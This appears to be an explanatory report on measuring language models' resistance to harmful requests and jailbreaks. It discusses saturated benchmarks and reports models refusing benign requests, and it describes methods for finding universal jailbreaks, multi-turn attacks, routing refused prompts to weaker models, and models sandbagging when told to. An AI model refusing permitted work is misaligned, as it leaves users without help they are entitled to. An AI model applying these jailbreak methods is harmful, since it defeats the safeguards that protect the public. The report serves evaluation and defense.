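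The best argument for the old lists is that some people do ask openly, and a model that refuses blunt requests turns them away. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, summarizing Wall Street Journal reporting, describes hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons.

Other cases look nothing like AdvBench. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* covers five cases from the company's September 2026 misuse report. In one, a user wanted help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning bird flu experiments. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said people rarely ask a model outright to build a biological weapon (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report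 Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*).

The cases in Anthropic's report are not a random sample, because a blunt request that the model refuses at once is less likely to lead to a long investigation. The report therefore can't show which kind of misuse is more common, but it shows that a list of openly harmful requests leaves out some of the cases that worry developers most.

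FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safeguards of AI systems, compared the two kinds of request directly in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers assembled 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half have an obviously harmful purpose. The other half are technical questions that state no purpose but ask for information with little legitimate use. The researchers sent every request ten times to each of four leading models, without any attack, and counted a request as answered if at least one response was harmful.

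None of the four models answered any of the 180 openly harmful requests. Of the 180 technical ones, Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. The openly harmful half is therefore saturated for these models, but the technical half still distinguishes Grok 4.5 from the other three. Outside experts disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives questions, which may have legitimate uses, but 11 of Grok's 15 answers were in other fields.

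### Attacks that represent real attackers

Direct requests simulate people who give up when refused, and published jailbreaks simulate people who copy a prompt from a forum. Such people probably outnumber skilled, patient attackers. A near-zero attack success rate is fair evidence that the model stops them, at least for the kinds of request in the benchmark.

A near-zero attack success rate is weaker evidence of how a model will respond to someone who changes approach after a refusal. The rewriting studies described above found that models with very low rates on familiar wording often complied once the wording changed. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* found wide gaps between models' single-turn and multi-turn results.

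Old attacks also become less useful as tests. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new prompts. A near-zero ASR on a static set of well-known jailbreaks may show only that the developer has patched those specific prompts.

### A judge that misses little

If the judge misses harmful responses, the measured ASR is too low. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. It missed 33% of the jailbreaks in biology and 11% in cybersecurity.

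If a judge misses about a quarter of harmful responses, a near-zero ASR still means the true rate is low, as long as the misses are spread evenly across types of harm. If a judge catches 76.4% of harmful responses and flags none in 520 trials, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.75% (one in 133), compared with 0.57% (one in 174) for a perfect judge. But if the judge consistently overlooks one type of harmful response, the result is no evidence about how often the model produces that type.

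The bigger difficulty is that the judge's miss rate is unknown for the strongest models. The 600 responses included 100 each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The human labelers at first marked five of the GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks, all of which the judge had missed, but they reversed all five in a blind second review. Without any confirmed jailbreaks from either model, the judge's miss rate on them can't be measured. The 23.6% miss rate comes entirely from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, which are less resistant to jailbreaks.

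### The same conduct outside the test

A model may refuse more carefully when it can tell it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models can deliberately do badly on tests when told to, but it reported no detected cases of models doing so unprompted. This offers some reassurance, but the evidence is about hiding capabilities rather than faking good behavior, and a model could easily learn that AdvBench-style wording signals a test.

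A near-zero attack success rate may not hold when a model is deployed under different conditions. When Timm and colleagues sent Claude Fable 5 their requests without an attack, Anthropic's API blocked every one before the model generated a response. The perfect score on these requests therefore measures the filter, not the model, and carries over only to products with the same filter.

A model with a low attack success rate (ASR) can still give harmful answers in real use. If 500 people each send one harmful request to a model that fails 1% of the time, about five of them will get a harmful answer. According to The Decoder, some ChatGPT users who asked about weapons and poisons received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. The article doesn't give the number of harmful answers or requests, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT did worse in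 use than in OpenAI's tests.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

No number of failed prompts can prove that nobody can get harmful content out of a model, because a single confirmed jailbreak would disprove it. Some testers therefore set out to break the model and record how much effort it takes.

The UK AI Security Institute looks for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on a wide range of harmful requests and get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By December 2025, it had found one in every system it had tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards also weaken under sustained pressure, based on Gray Swan's newer tracker, but gives no figures.

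The effort needed to break the safeguards of some models has risen sharply. Davies reported times of ten minutes and seven hours for biological misuse attacks on two models released six months apart. The UK AI Security Institute explains that the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the ten-minute case, but had to develop a new attack in the seven-hour case. A novice would presumably need far longer.

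This comparison covers two models in one of the best-defended fields, so it can't establish a general trend. In its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government describes the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The institute is more careful and stresses that progress has been uneven. Davies reports that among the latest models at the time, some took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The institute also found that, even within one field, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

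### FAR.AI's comparison of attack costs

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and built software to combine them. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. All the attacks are static. Some include a follow-up message, but its text is fixed in advance.

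Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests against four models would have been very expensive, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each field and kept it for a given model and field if it worked on at least half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests with the same threshold, then tried those that passed on the full set of 72 requests in that field. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. The researchers ran these tests in June and July 2026.

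| Model | Requests answered without an attack (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

A near-zero ASR on direct requests doesn't establish that a model is robust to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only one request when asked directly, even with ten tries at each request. When the same researchers attacked both models, using the same requests and judge, they found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

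The results also differ by field. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, including the two that failed in other fields. The expert's attacks produced ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other fields stayed about the same or rose.

#### How firm the dollar figures are

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar figures. The headline costs are the money spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find just one, correcting for jailbreaks that are variations on the same idea. If the attacker first screens out weak candidates, the cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. If the attacker fully tests every candidate, the cost rises to $719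 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

This last estimate keeps the models in the same order but no longer shows a hundredfold gap between the weakest and strongest. The easiest field to attack also depends on the method. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of cybersecurity attacks on Grok 4.5 at $24 and calls cybersecurity the model's weakest field. In the paper's estimate for a single jailbreak with screening, cybersecurity costs $206, the most of the four fields in which Grok failed. The summary also states that $58 bought an attack that worked in every field, but the paper only requires a jailbreak to work in one.

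The $14,200 figure is a zero-failure bound like the one for AdvBench, converted into money. It reflects how much the researchers searched without success, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 1,000 random combinations worked on either model, so at most about 0.3% of such combinations would. But with more than 100 million valid combinations, thousands of working ones could remain. An attacker who adapts to the model's responses might also find a jailbreak for less, since the researchers left out this kind of attack because of its cost.

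The judge's misses matter more here than they do for a clean list. If the judge catches only 76.4% of harmful responses, an attack that really works 90% of the time would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. An attack would have to work about 98% of the time to pass. The miss rate must be lower for some attacks, since hundreds passed, but the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably still too low. A few attacks may also have come close to the threshold on the two strongest models, despite their counts of zero.

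### Whether a costly attack counts as safety

A developer could reasonably object that perfect robustness is the wrong standard, since locks and passwords are useful even though they don't stop everyone. If a jailbreak used to take ten minutes with a known trick and now takes a specialist seven hours, many people who would have succeeded before will give up. The extra time also gives the developer more chances to notice the attempts and ban the account.

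This objection is right, and testers increasingly consider how much effort an attack takes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a framework for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, and two of its four scores measure how easy a jailbreak is to find and to use (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar case for strong safeguards on the most capable models. Other developers will eventually build models with the same dangerous abilities more cheaply, and some will be poorly defended. Until then, governments and researchers have time to prepare, a period sometimes called an *adaptation buffer*.

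A high attack cost gives the public less protection against well-funded attackers. Fourteen thousand dollars would deter most individuals but not a government laboratory. An attacker also has to pay to find a universal jailbreak only once, and can then use it for many requests and share it until the developer blocks it.

Attackers can also switch to another model. In the chikungunya case, Business Standard reports, the user reached Claude through an intermediary platform that automatically passed refused prompts to models with weaker safeguards. Claude's refusal still has value if those models know less about virology, but if they know as much, the attacker loses very little, and the attack is only as hard as breaking the weakest model that can do the job.

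## Harder and more contextual requests

When a model refuses every request in a test set, testers can use stronger attacks or write requests whose harm is more difficult to see. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote harder requests after their older sets became saturated, but some of the replacements were nearly as easy.

### Four ways to make a request harder

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give away the ending of a certain mystery novel. The model refuses the direct request "Who did it?" The table shows four harder versions of this request.

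| Method | Harmless example | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the intent | The user asks for an essay on whose alibi collapses in the last chapter. | The essay would name the culprit. |
| Supply context that changes the meaning | The user asks for a summary of the last chapter, having mentioned that it is for a friend who is halfway through. | An ordinary request has become a spoiler. |
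| Choose a dual-use subject | The user asks for a list of the clues, which could help a teacher plan a lesson or a reader guess the ending. | Whether the answer does harm depends on its detail and on who reads it. |
| Ask for actions through tools | The user asks an assistant with access to email to send the last page to the whole book club. | The harm is in what the assistant does, even if its written reply is innocent. |

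HarmBench's contextual behaviors supply context as background text, but context can also be a fact about the user, such as their age. OpenAI has separate tests for users it believes are under 18, because an answer that is fine for an adult may break its rules for teenagers. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that family of models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 0.808 for eating disorders to 0.987 for self-harm on the six tests, so some scores were still far from the maximum.

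Dual-use subjects seem somewhat harder than openly dangerous ones. In the OpenAI biology tests discussed earlier, all six models responded safely to dual-use prompts less often than to severe ones, by about two or three points. Severe prompts ask for more dangerous help, but they are presumably easier to recognize.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI replaced its saturated standard set with the Production Benchmarks, which it first used in 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. The items are conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use. OpenAI says they cover several languages, as the old set did, but are "highly multiturn", meaning they have several rounds of prompt and response. OpenAI grades the responses as it did for the standard set, and turns off its filters and other safeguards outside the model during the test.

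The company also deliberately made the set hard by building it around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives scores for seven models, four of which appear here.

| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
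| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
| Gore | 0.800 | 0.831 | 0.800 | 0.708 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.916 | 0.966 | 0.938 | 0.973 |

Parts of this set were already close to saturation. All seven models scored at least 0.987 on nonviolent illicit behavior, so that category barely distinguishes them. Scores varied most on gore, from 0.585 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.877 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Gore is also the only category in which OpenAI found the GPT-5.6 models different from their predecessors.

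Some of the other differences are smaller than they look. The extremism scores are all consistent with a sample of 53 conversations. If that is the sample size, the drop from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 to 0.925 for GPT-5.5 is a difference of four conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a paired test, which uses only the conversations where two models got different verdicts. The test found no statistically significant difference on hate, where GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 and its predecessor 0.904. Only gore and sexual content changed significantly, and both got worse.

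#### Why the scores are not failure rates

OpenAI warns that error rates on the Production Benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, so a score of 0.948 on sexual content does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol breaks the rules in 5% of real conversations. A separate forecast in the July card shows how much error rates on the benchmarks differ from those in ordinary use.

To make the forecast, OpenAI sampled text conversations with GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data. It replaced the last reply in each with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and an automated system labeled the new replies. OpenAI expected about 0.07% of Sol's replies to contain disallowed sexual content. The benchmark failure rate, 5.2%, is about 75 times as high.

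The two methods also show different trends. On the benchmark, Sol did slightly better on sexual content than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In the forecast, the violation rate rose 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the automated labels are imprecise for rare behavior, so the rise may be partly due to chance. Still, a benchmark of difficult cases can miss a change in ordinary ones.

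Scores are also comparable only within one table, even for the same model. In the May card, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 on hate and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.904. In the August update, both scored 1.000. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time and that it retests the latest versions of older models. Because both models rose to a perfect score, a change in the test is the more likely explanation. The Production Benchmarks are therefore not strictly a fixed set.

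### Hidden intent and harmful actions in the Astra tests

OpenAI went further in September 2026, testing GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. The model has to recognize the danger from the conversation as a whole and calm the situation. OpenAI also ran the test with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations.

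OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on all of these sets. But a model could score well on them by treating every sad or angry user as dangerous, so it would help to also see results on conversations that contain the same warning signs but have an innocent explanation. The drop in refusals of harmless requests mentioned above is for requests in general, not for these conversations specifically.

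OpenAI's agentic tests cover requests for action made to an *agent*, a model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account. The judge has to examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote, because an agent could refuse a request after carrying out half of it. The conversations again resemble difficult examples from real use, including some in which the user has connected ChatGPT to other services. OpenAI found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognizing and not acting on harmful requests of this kind, such as requests for help with fraud or with planning an attack.

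Public tests of harmful agents go back at least to *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), which has 110 base tasks that an agent carries out with simulated tools. The tasks are openly malicious, so the requests are harder only because they call for actions. Even so, the leading models of the time complied surprisingly often without any jailbreak.

By 2026, asking for actions was no longer enough to make a test difficult, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested six models in wholly or partly synthetic agentic environments and on chat conversations from real use. Scores ranged from 0.975 to 1.000 in the wholly synthetic environments, from 0.963 to 0.997 in the partly synthetic ones (for which one model has no score), and from 0.928 to 0.986 on the real chats. Every model did worst on the chats, even though these asked only for text. Astra, the most capable of the six, scored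 0.970 on them, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983. The source of the requests seems to have mattered more than whether they involved tools.

OpenAI has kept using these tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on challenging prompts and agentic requests.

### Anthropic's rewritten requests

Anthropic's attempt at a harder test shows that rewriting requests does not always make them difficult. Its single-turn tests had become saturated, with recent models refusing nearly all clearly harmful requests and answering nearly all benign ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experimental replacements for both the harmful-request and benign-request tests.

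Anthropic generated prompts automatically in 14 policy areas, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts in each, for a total of 140,000. The older set had 6,000 prompts, all written by hand. Anthropic then made the new harmful prompts less explicit and gave the benign ones elaborate justifications or an academic setting. All the new prompts are in English.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
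|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.18% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.28% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.40% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.62% | 6.01% |

Scores on the harmful half of the benchmark were near the maximum from its first published use. All four models scored within a point of each other, and Anthropic found only marginal differences from the older test.

Mild rewriting may be part of the reason. In the one harmful example Anthropic published, the rewritten version drops the stated criminal purpose but keeps a choice of victims and a plan that make the purpose fairly plain. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* used much heavier literary disguises, and its judges counted 9.2% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, as harmful. The two evaluations also used different judges, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the rewriting.

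Adding prompts to a saturated test can make differences between models statistically significant even when they are too small to matter to users. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 was significantly safer than Opus 4.6, by 0.1 points, but its staff found no meaningful difference when they read the responses. If each model gave two independent responses to each of the 70,000 harmful prompts, one in each of its two modes, a gap of 0.1 points is about three standard errors. With 3,000 responses per model, it would be less than half a standard error. Three standard errors is an overestimate, because Anthropic made several versions of each prompt, so the responses are not really independent.

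The benign half was much more informative about the older models. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of the benign requests, about 200 times the rate of Opus 4.6. In one example, a user introduces themselves as a medical student, describes an upcoming presentation at length, and then asks for common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 refused because the long introduction looked like an attempt to seem legitimate. Opus 4.6 answered because the question itself was harmless. Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate fell from 11.69% to 5.32% when it had more time to reason.

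Sonnet's caution had some basis, since people who want harmful help also invent respectable reasons. The scores don't show whether Opus 4.6 is also more likely than Sonnet to comply when a long justification precedes a dangerous request, because only the benign requests were given elaborate justifications, while the harmful ones were made vaguer. Adding the same introductions to both sets of requests would be a better test.

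For Opus 4.6, the benign half was as saturated as the harmful one. Anthropic called both sets experimental and expected to modify them further.

### When people disagree about the right answer

The most serious objection to harder requests, and one with good evidence behind it, is that a low score may mean only that the model follows a different policy from the tester's. The right response to a blunt request for a weapon is clear, but reasonable people start to disagree about what the model should do as the harm becomes less explicit.

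Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on about 700 ambiguous single-turn exchanges, reviewing the responses for patterns instead of giving an overall score. Opus 4.6 refused a question about how a nerve agent's effects vary between groups of people, because the wording suggested someone choosing a target. Opus 4.5 answered it as a question about emergency medicine, and Anthropic acknowledges that the information is standard in emergency training. Opus 4.6 was more willing to help with a machining question related to firearms. It began with general information about milling, while Opus 4.5 immediately brought up firearms and gave no general milling information. Whether either model passed on these questions would depend on whose judgment the tester adopted.

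Outside testers may also disagree with the developer about which requests a model should refuse. The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested Astra and its safeguards with BioTIER. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. On OpenAI's own severe biology prompts, 99.8% of Astra's responses were safe, even without the external safeguards. The two organizations used different prompts and counted different things, since a response can be safe without being a refusal. But some of the 17.1% that Astra did not refuse may be requests that OpenAI allows it to answer.

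Gore raises the same doubt. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* describes it as the only category of difficult prompts that Astra has not saturated, and suggests that many of the remaining violations may be harmless. These responses break OpenAI's policy against graphic or gratuitous gore, but readers who don't agree with that rule may not care.

A developer can also change which requests its models refuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the two models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. That adjustment might change later scores on ambiguous requests, even if the models understand requests no better than before.

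#### Using only clear cases

Testers can respond by dropping every item that experts disagree on. Taken too far, this leads back to saturation, because the clearest cases are often the most bluntly worded. In FAR.AI's comparison, none of the four leading models answered any of the 180 openly harmful requests.

However, a harmful request can be hard for a model to recognize and still have a clear right answer. In OpenAI's tests of hidden intent, no single message reveals the user's intent, but a person who reads the whole conversation may have little doubt about it. A model that fails such an item has missed something. To find these items, a tester could show experts the full context and keep only the items they agree on.

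#### Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

As the tests of general caution showed, harmless requests help to reveal whether a model tells the two kinds apart or simply refuses more. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the first of these abilities with a single number:

d′ = z(H) + z(B)

H is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, and B is the share of harmless requests that it answers. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better, regardless of how readily it refuses. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's published figures for biology.

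| Test | Model | Harmful or dual-use, handled safely | Harmless, answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's BioTIER | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% | 2.7 |
| SecureBio's BioTIER | GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% | 2.6 |
| OpenAI, severe prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% | 3.9 |
| OpenAI, severe prompts | GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.8% | 4.9 |
| OpenAI, dual-use prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 98.9% | 3.6 |
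| OpenAI, dual-use prompts | GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 97.8% | 3.9 |

On SecureBio's test, Astra refused many more of the harmful requests than Sol but was no better at distinguishing them from harmless ones, so a lower threshold for refusing could explain the whole improvement. Astra did seem better at making this distinction on OpenAI's severe prompts, but the gain on the dual-use prompts was small.

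These d′ values are rough because the formula assumes normal distributions and a few responses can change d′ a lot when rates are near 100%. SecureBio tested the models with their safeguards and OpenAI tested them without, so the stricter threshold could come from the filters rather than Astra itself. Even so, without the results on harmless requests, a reader would probably take the rise from 66.2% to 82.9% as evidence that Astra had become better at recognizing dangerous biology.

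#### Grading the answer instead of the request

Testers can also judge how much harm a model's answer could do, rather than whether the model should have refused. This suits dual-use subjects, where a general explanation may be harmless but a detailed procedure dangerous. OpenAI has applied a similar idea in training its models since GPT-5, using a method it calls *safe-completions*. The method rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, whereas older training taught a model either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request was allowed. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking was safer than o3, especially on dual-use prompts, that its remaining failures were less severe, and that it was more helpful overall.

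Pass-or-fail scoring counts a mild violation the same as a serious one, so it can't show a drop in severity. On the Production Benchmarks, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on exploitative sexual content, but when OpenAI's researchers read the responses, they judged the violations to be of low severity. SecureBio similarly noted about its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol that responses other than refusals can differ considerably in risk.

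Graded scores would help here, as they did in StrongREJECT, but the grades should measure potential harm, because an answer to a dual-use question can be specific and convincing without being dangerous. Grading does not settle policy disagreements about how much detail is too much, but it makes them easier to see because readers can tell a borderline answer from a dangerous one.

### Choosing items that earlier models failed

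Building a test from known failures is a quick way to make it hard, but it biases comparisons between models. Suppose two equally safe models, A and B, each fail on 200 of 10,000 conversations, and 100 of those failures are shared. On a test built from the 200 conversations that A failed, A's original responses score 0% and B's score 50%. A test built from B's failures would reverse the result. If the two models' failures were unrelated, B would fail only about four of A's 200 conversations and score 98%.

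The set also misses the 100 conversations on which only B fails. When A is the old model and B the new one, the test will show that the developer fixed many old problems but can't show the new ones.

Chance adds to the bias. A model's responses can vary between runs, so some of A's 200 failures may have been bad luck. If A fails on each of these conversations only half of the time, it will score about 50% on a second run, even though nobody has changed it.

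The bias is plain in OpenAI's static jailbreak test because attackers wrote its prompts to beat earlier GPT models. It is less obvious in the Production Benchmarks. In the July table, GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking both beat GPT-5.6 Sol on extremism and gore, though they should have the lowest scores if earlier models were at a large disadvantage. OpenAI first used the set before any of these models came out, so the original selection probably disadvantaged the models of early 2025 most.

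Testers can avoid this problem by selecting difficult items with a model outside the comparison, or by collecting an equal number of failures from each model compared. They can also report results on a random sample of ordinary conversations alongside results on the difficult ones, as OpenAI did with its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol.

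## Tests with multi-turn and adaptive attackers

Testers can keep an old list of behaviors and pursue each one over several exchanges, or *turns*, instead of writing harder requests. Models that refuse nearly every direct request often do worse in these multi-turn tests, and models with similar single-message scores can get very different multi-turn scores.

### Why a conversation can succeed where one message fails

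The model in the earlier example, which must never give away the ending of a mystery novel, refuses to name the murderer. Over several messages, though, it might discuss who was in the house that night, whose alibi holds up and which clue matters most. Together, these answers give away the ending even though no single one does.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, notes that many safety mechanisms work best when the harmful intent is explicit and confined to one message. By the time the goal of a conversation becomes clear, the model may have accepted the conversation's premise and written some of the material. Training may contribute to the problem. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often use short, single-turn conversations to train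 models to refuse.

A conversation also gives the attacker information, since a refusal may show what the model objected to. And each message is another chance for the model to make a mistake, even if the attacker learns nothing. A multi-turn score combines all these effects, so it can't show which one caused a failure.

### Scripts, simulated users and attackers who start again

Multi-turn tests differ in who writes the user's messages and in what happens after a refusal.

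| Design | Who writes the user's messages | Can the user start again after failing? | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The tester, beforehand | No | The model handles these particular conversations safely |
| Simulated user | A language model that plays a role and reacts to each reply | Usually not | The model is safe with users who behave like this one |
| Adaptive attacker with restarts | A person or program searching for any approach that works | Yes, within a budget | This attacker failed within this budget |

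A fixed script is easy to run and repeat, but it may stop making sense partway through. For example, the user's third message might thank the model for help it refused to give. If the script also includes the assistant's earlier replies, the model has to continue from answers it might never have given.

A simulated user avoids this problem because its messages depend on the model's replies. But this also means that two models no longer get the same test. The simulated user may be persistent with a model that refuses early and friendly with one that complies.

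An attacker who can start over most closely resembles a determined person with chat access and free time. Test results with this kind of attacker depend heavily on how many attempts the tester allows.

### Worst-case defender success

OpenAI reports its multi-turn jailbreak results as *worst-case defender success*. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Suppose that one attempt at behavior i succeeds with probability pᵢ and that attempts are independent. The expected score for a list of behaviors is then:

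W(n) = average of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all the behaviors

In a hypothetical example, model A always produces the harmful output for one behavior in ten and never for the others, while model B produces it 10% of the time for every behavior.

| Attempts allowed (n) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% |

The two models look equally safe after one attempt per behavior. After twenty, model A still refuses nine out of ten harmful behaviors, while model B complies with nearly all of them. A single score cannot show how attack success changes with the number of attempts, n, and a worst-case score means little unless the tester states n. Because real attempts are not independent, testers have to measure this curve rather than calculate it from the single-attempt success rate.

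Large budgets also magnify the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, a model that never does anything wrong will score only about 60% at n = 50.

### Human attackers in 2024

By 2024, researchers were reporting attack success rates (ASRs) near zero for several new defenses, mostly against automated attacks that send a single message. Li and colleagues asked experienced human attackers to try to break four such defenses through a chat interface. Most of Li's team worked at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing.

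The tests used 240 HarmBench behaviors, and all four defenses were built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Each attacker had up to 30 minutes per behavior. If the attempt succeeded only in part, another attacker started from scratch, and one more could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. GPT-4o then checked the successes the reviewers had approved.

On the three defenses with public weights, the human ASR per behavior was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined ASR of six automated attacks, which counted a behavior if any of the six succeeded. On the fourth defense, Gray Swan's closed model Cygnet, human attackers succeeded on 70.4% of the behaviors, while automated attacks had a 0% ASR in Cygnet's original paper. The setups differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this large shows that the 0% result was due as much to the choice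 of attacks as to the strength of the defense.

The study can't show how much of the difference comes from using several messages, because the attackers were also people instead of programs and could change the model's temperature. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but the researchers did not test how many attacks would still have worked with a single message.

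Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, with the models' replies and sensitive material removed. Anyone who sends these messages to a new model is running a fixed script, which won't adapt to the model as the people who wrote it did.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

In May 2026, Cisco published a comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. It sent each model 2,006 single prompts, including static attacks such as paraphrase and impersonation, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. Single-turn ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% of prompts, and multi-turn ASR from 7.89% to 88.30% of attacks. The table lists nine of the models in order of single-turn ASR.

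| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

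Models rank very differently on multi-turn attacks than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning are 0.1 points apart on single prompts but 80 points apart on multi-turn attacks.

The multi-turn test also separates models that the single-turn test can't tell apart. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 differ by about half a point on single prompts, which is about one standard error, but by 13.5 points on multi-turn attacks. The roughly 466 attacks on each model came from only about 97 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation may succeed or fail together. Even if each conversation counts as one trial, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real.

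It is less clear that the extra turns caused the changes between the two columns. An attacker with several turns can begin with the best single prompt, so multi-turn attacks should do at least as well on the same behaviors. Yet all three Nova models had a much lower ASR on the multi-turn attacks, so the two halves of the test must differ in more than the number of turns, perhaps in the behaviors they cover or the kinds of disguise they use. Cisco doesn't claim to have used the same behaviors in both, and it chose some prompts because they had worked well before.

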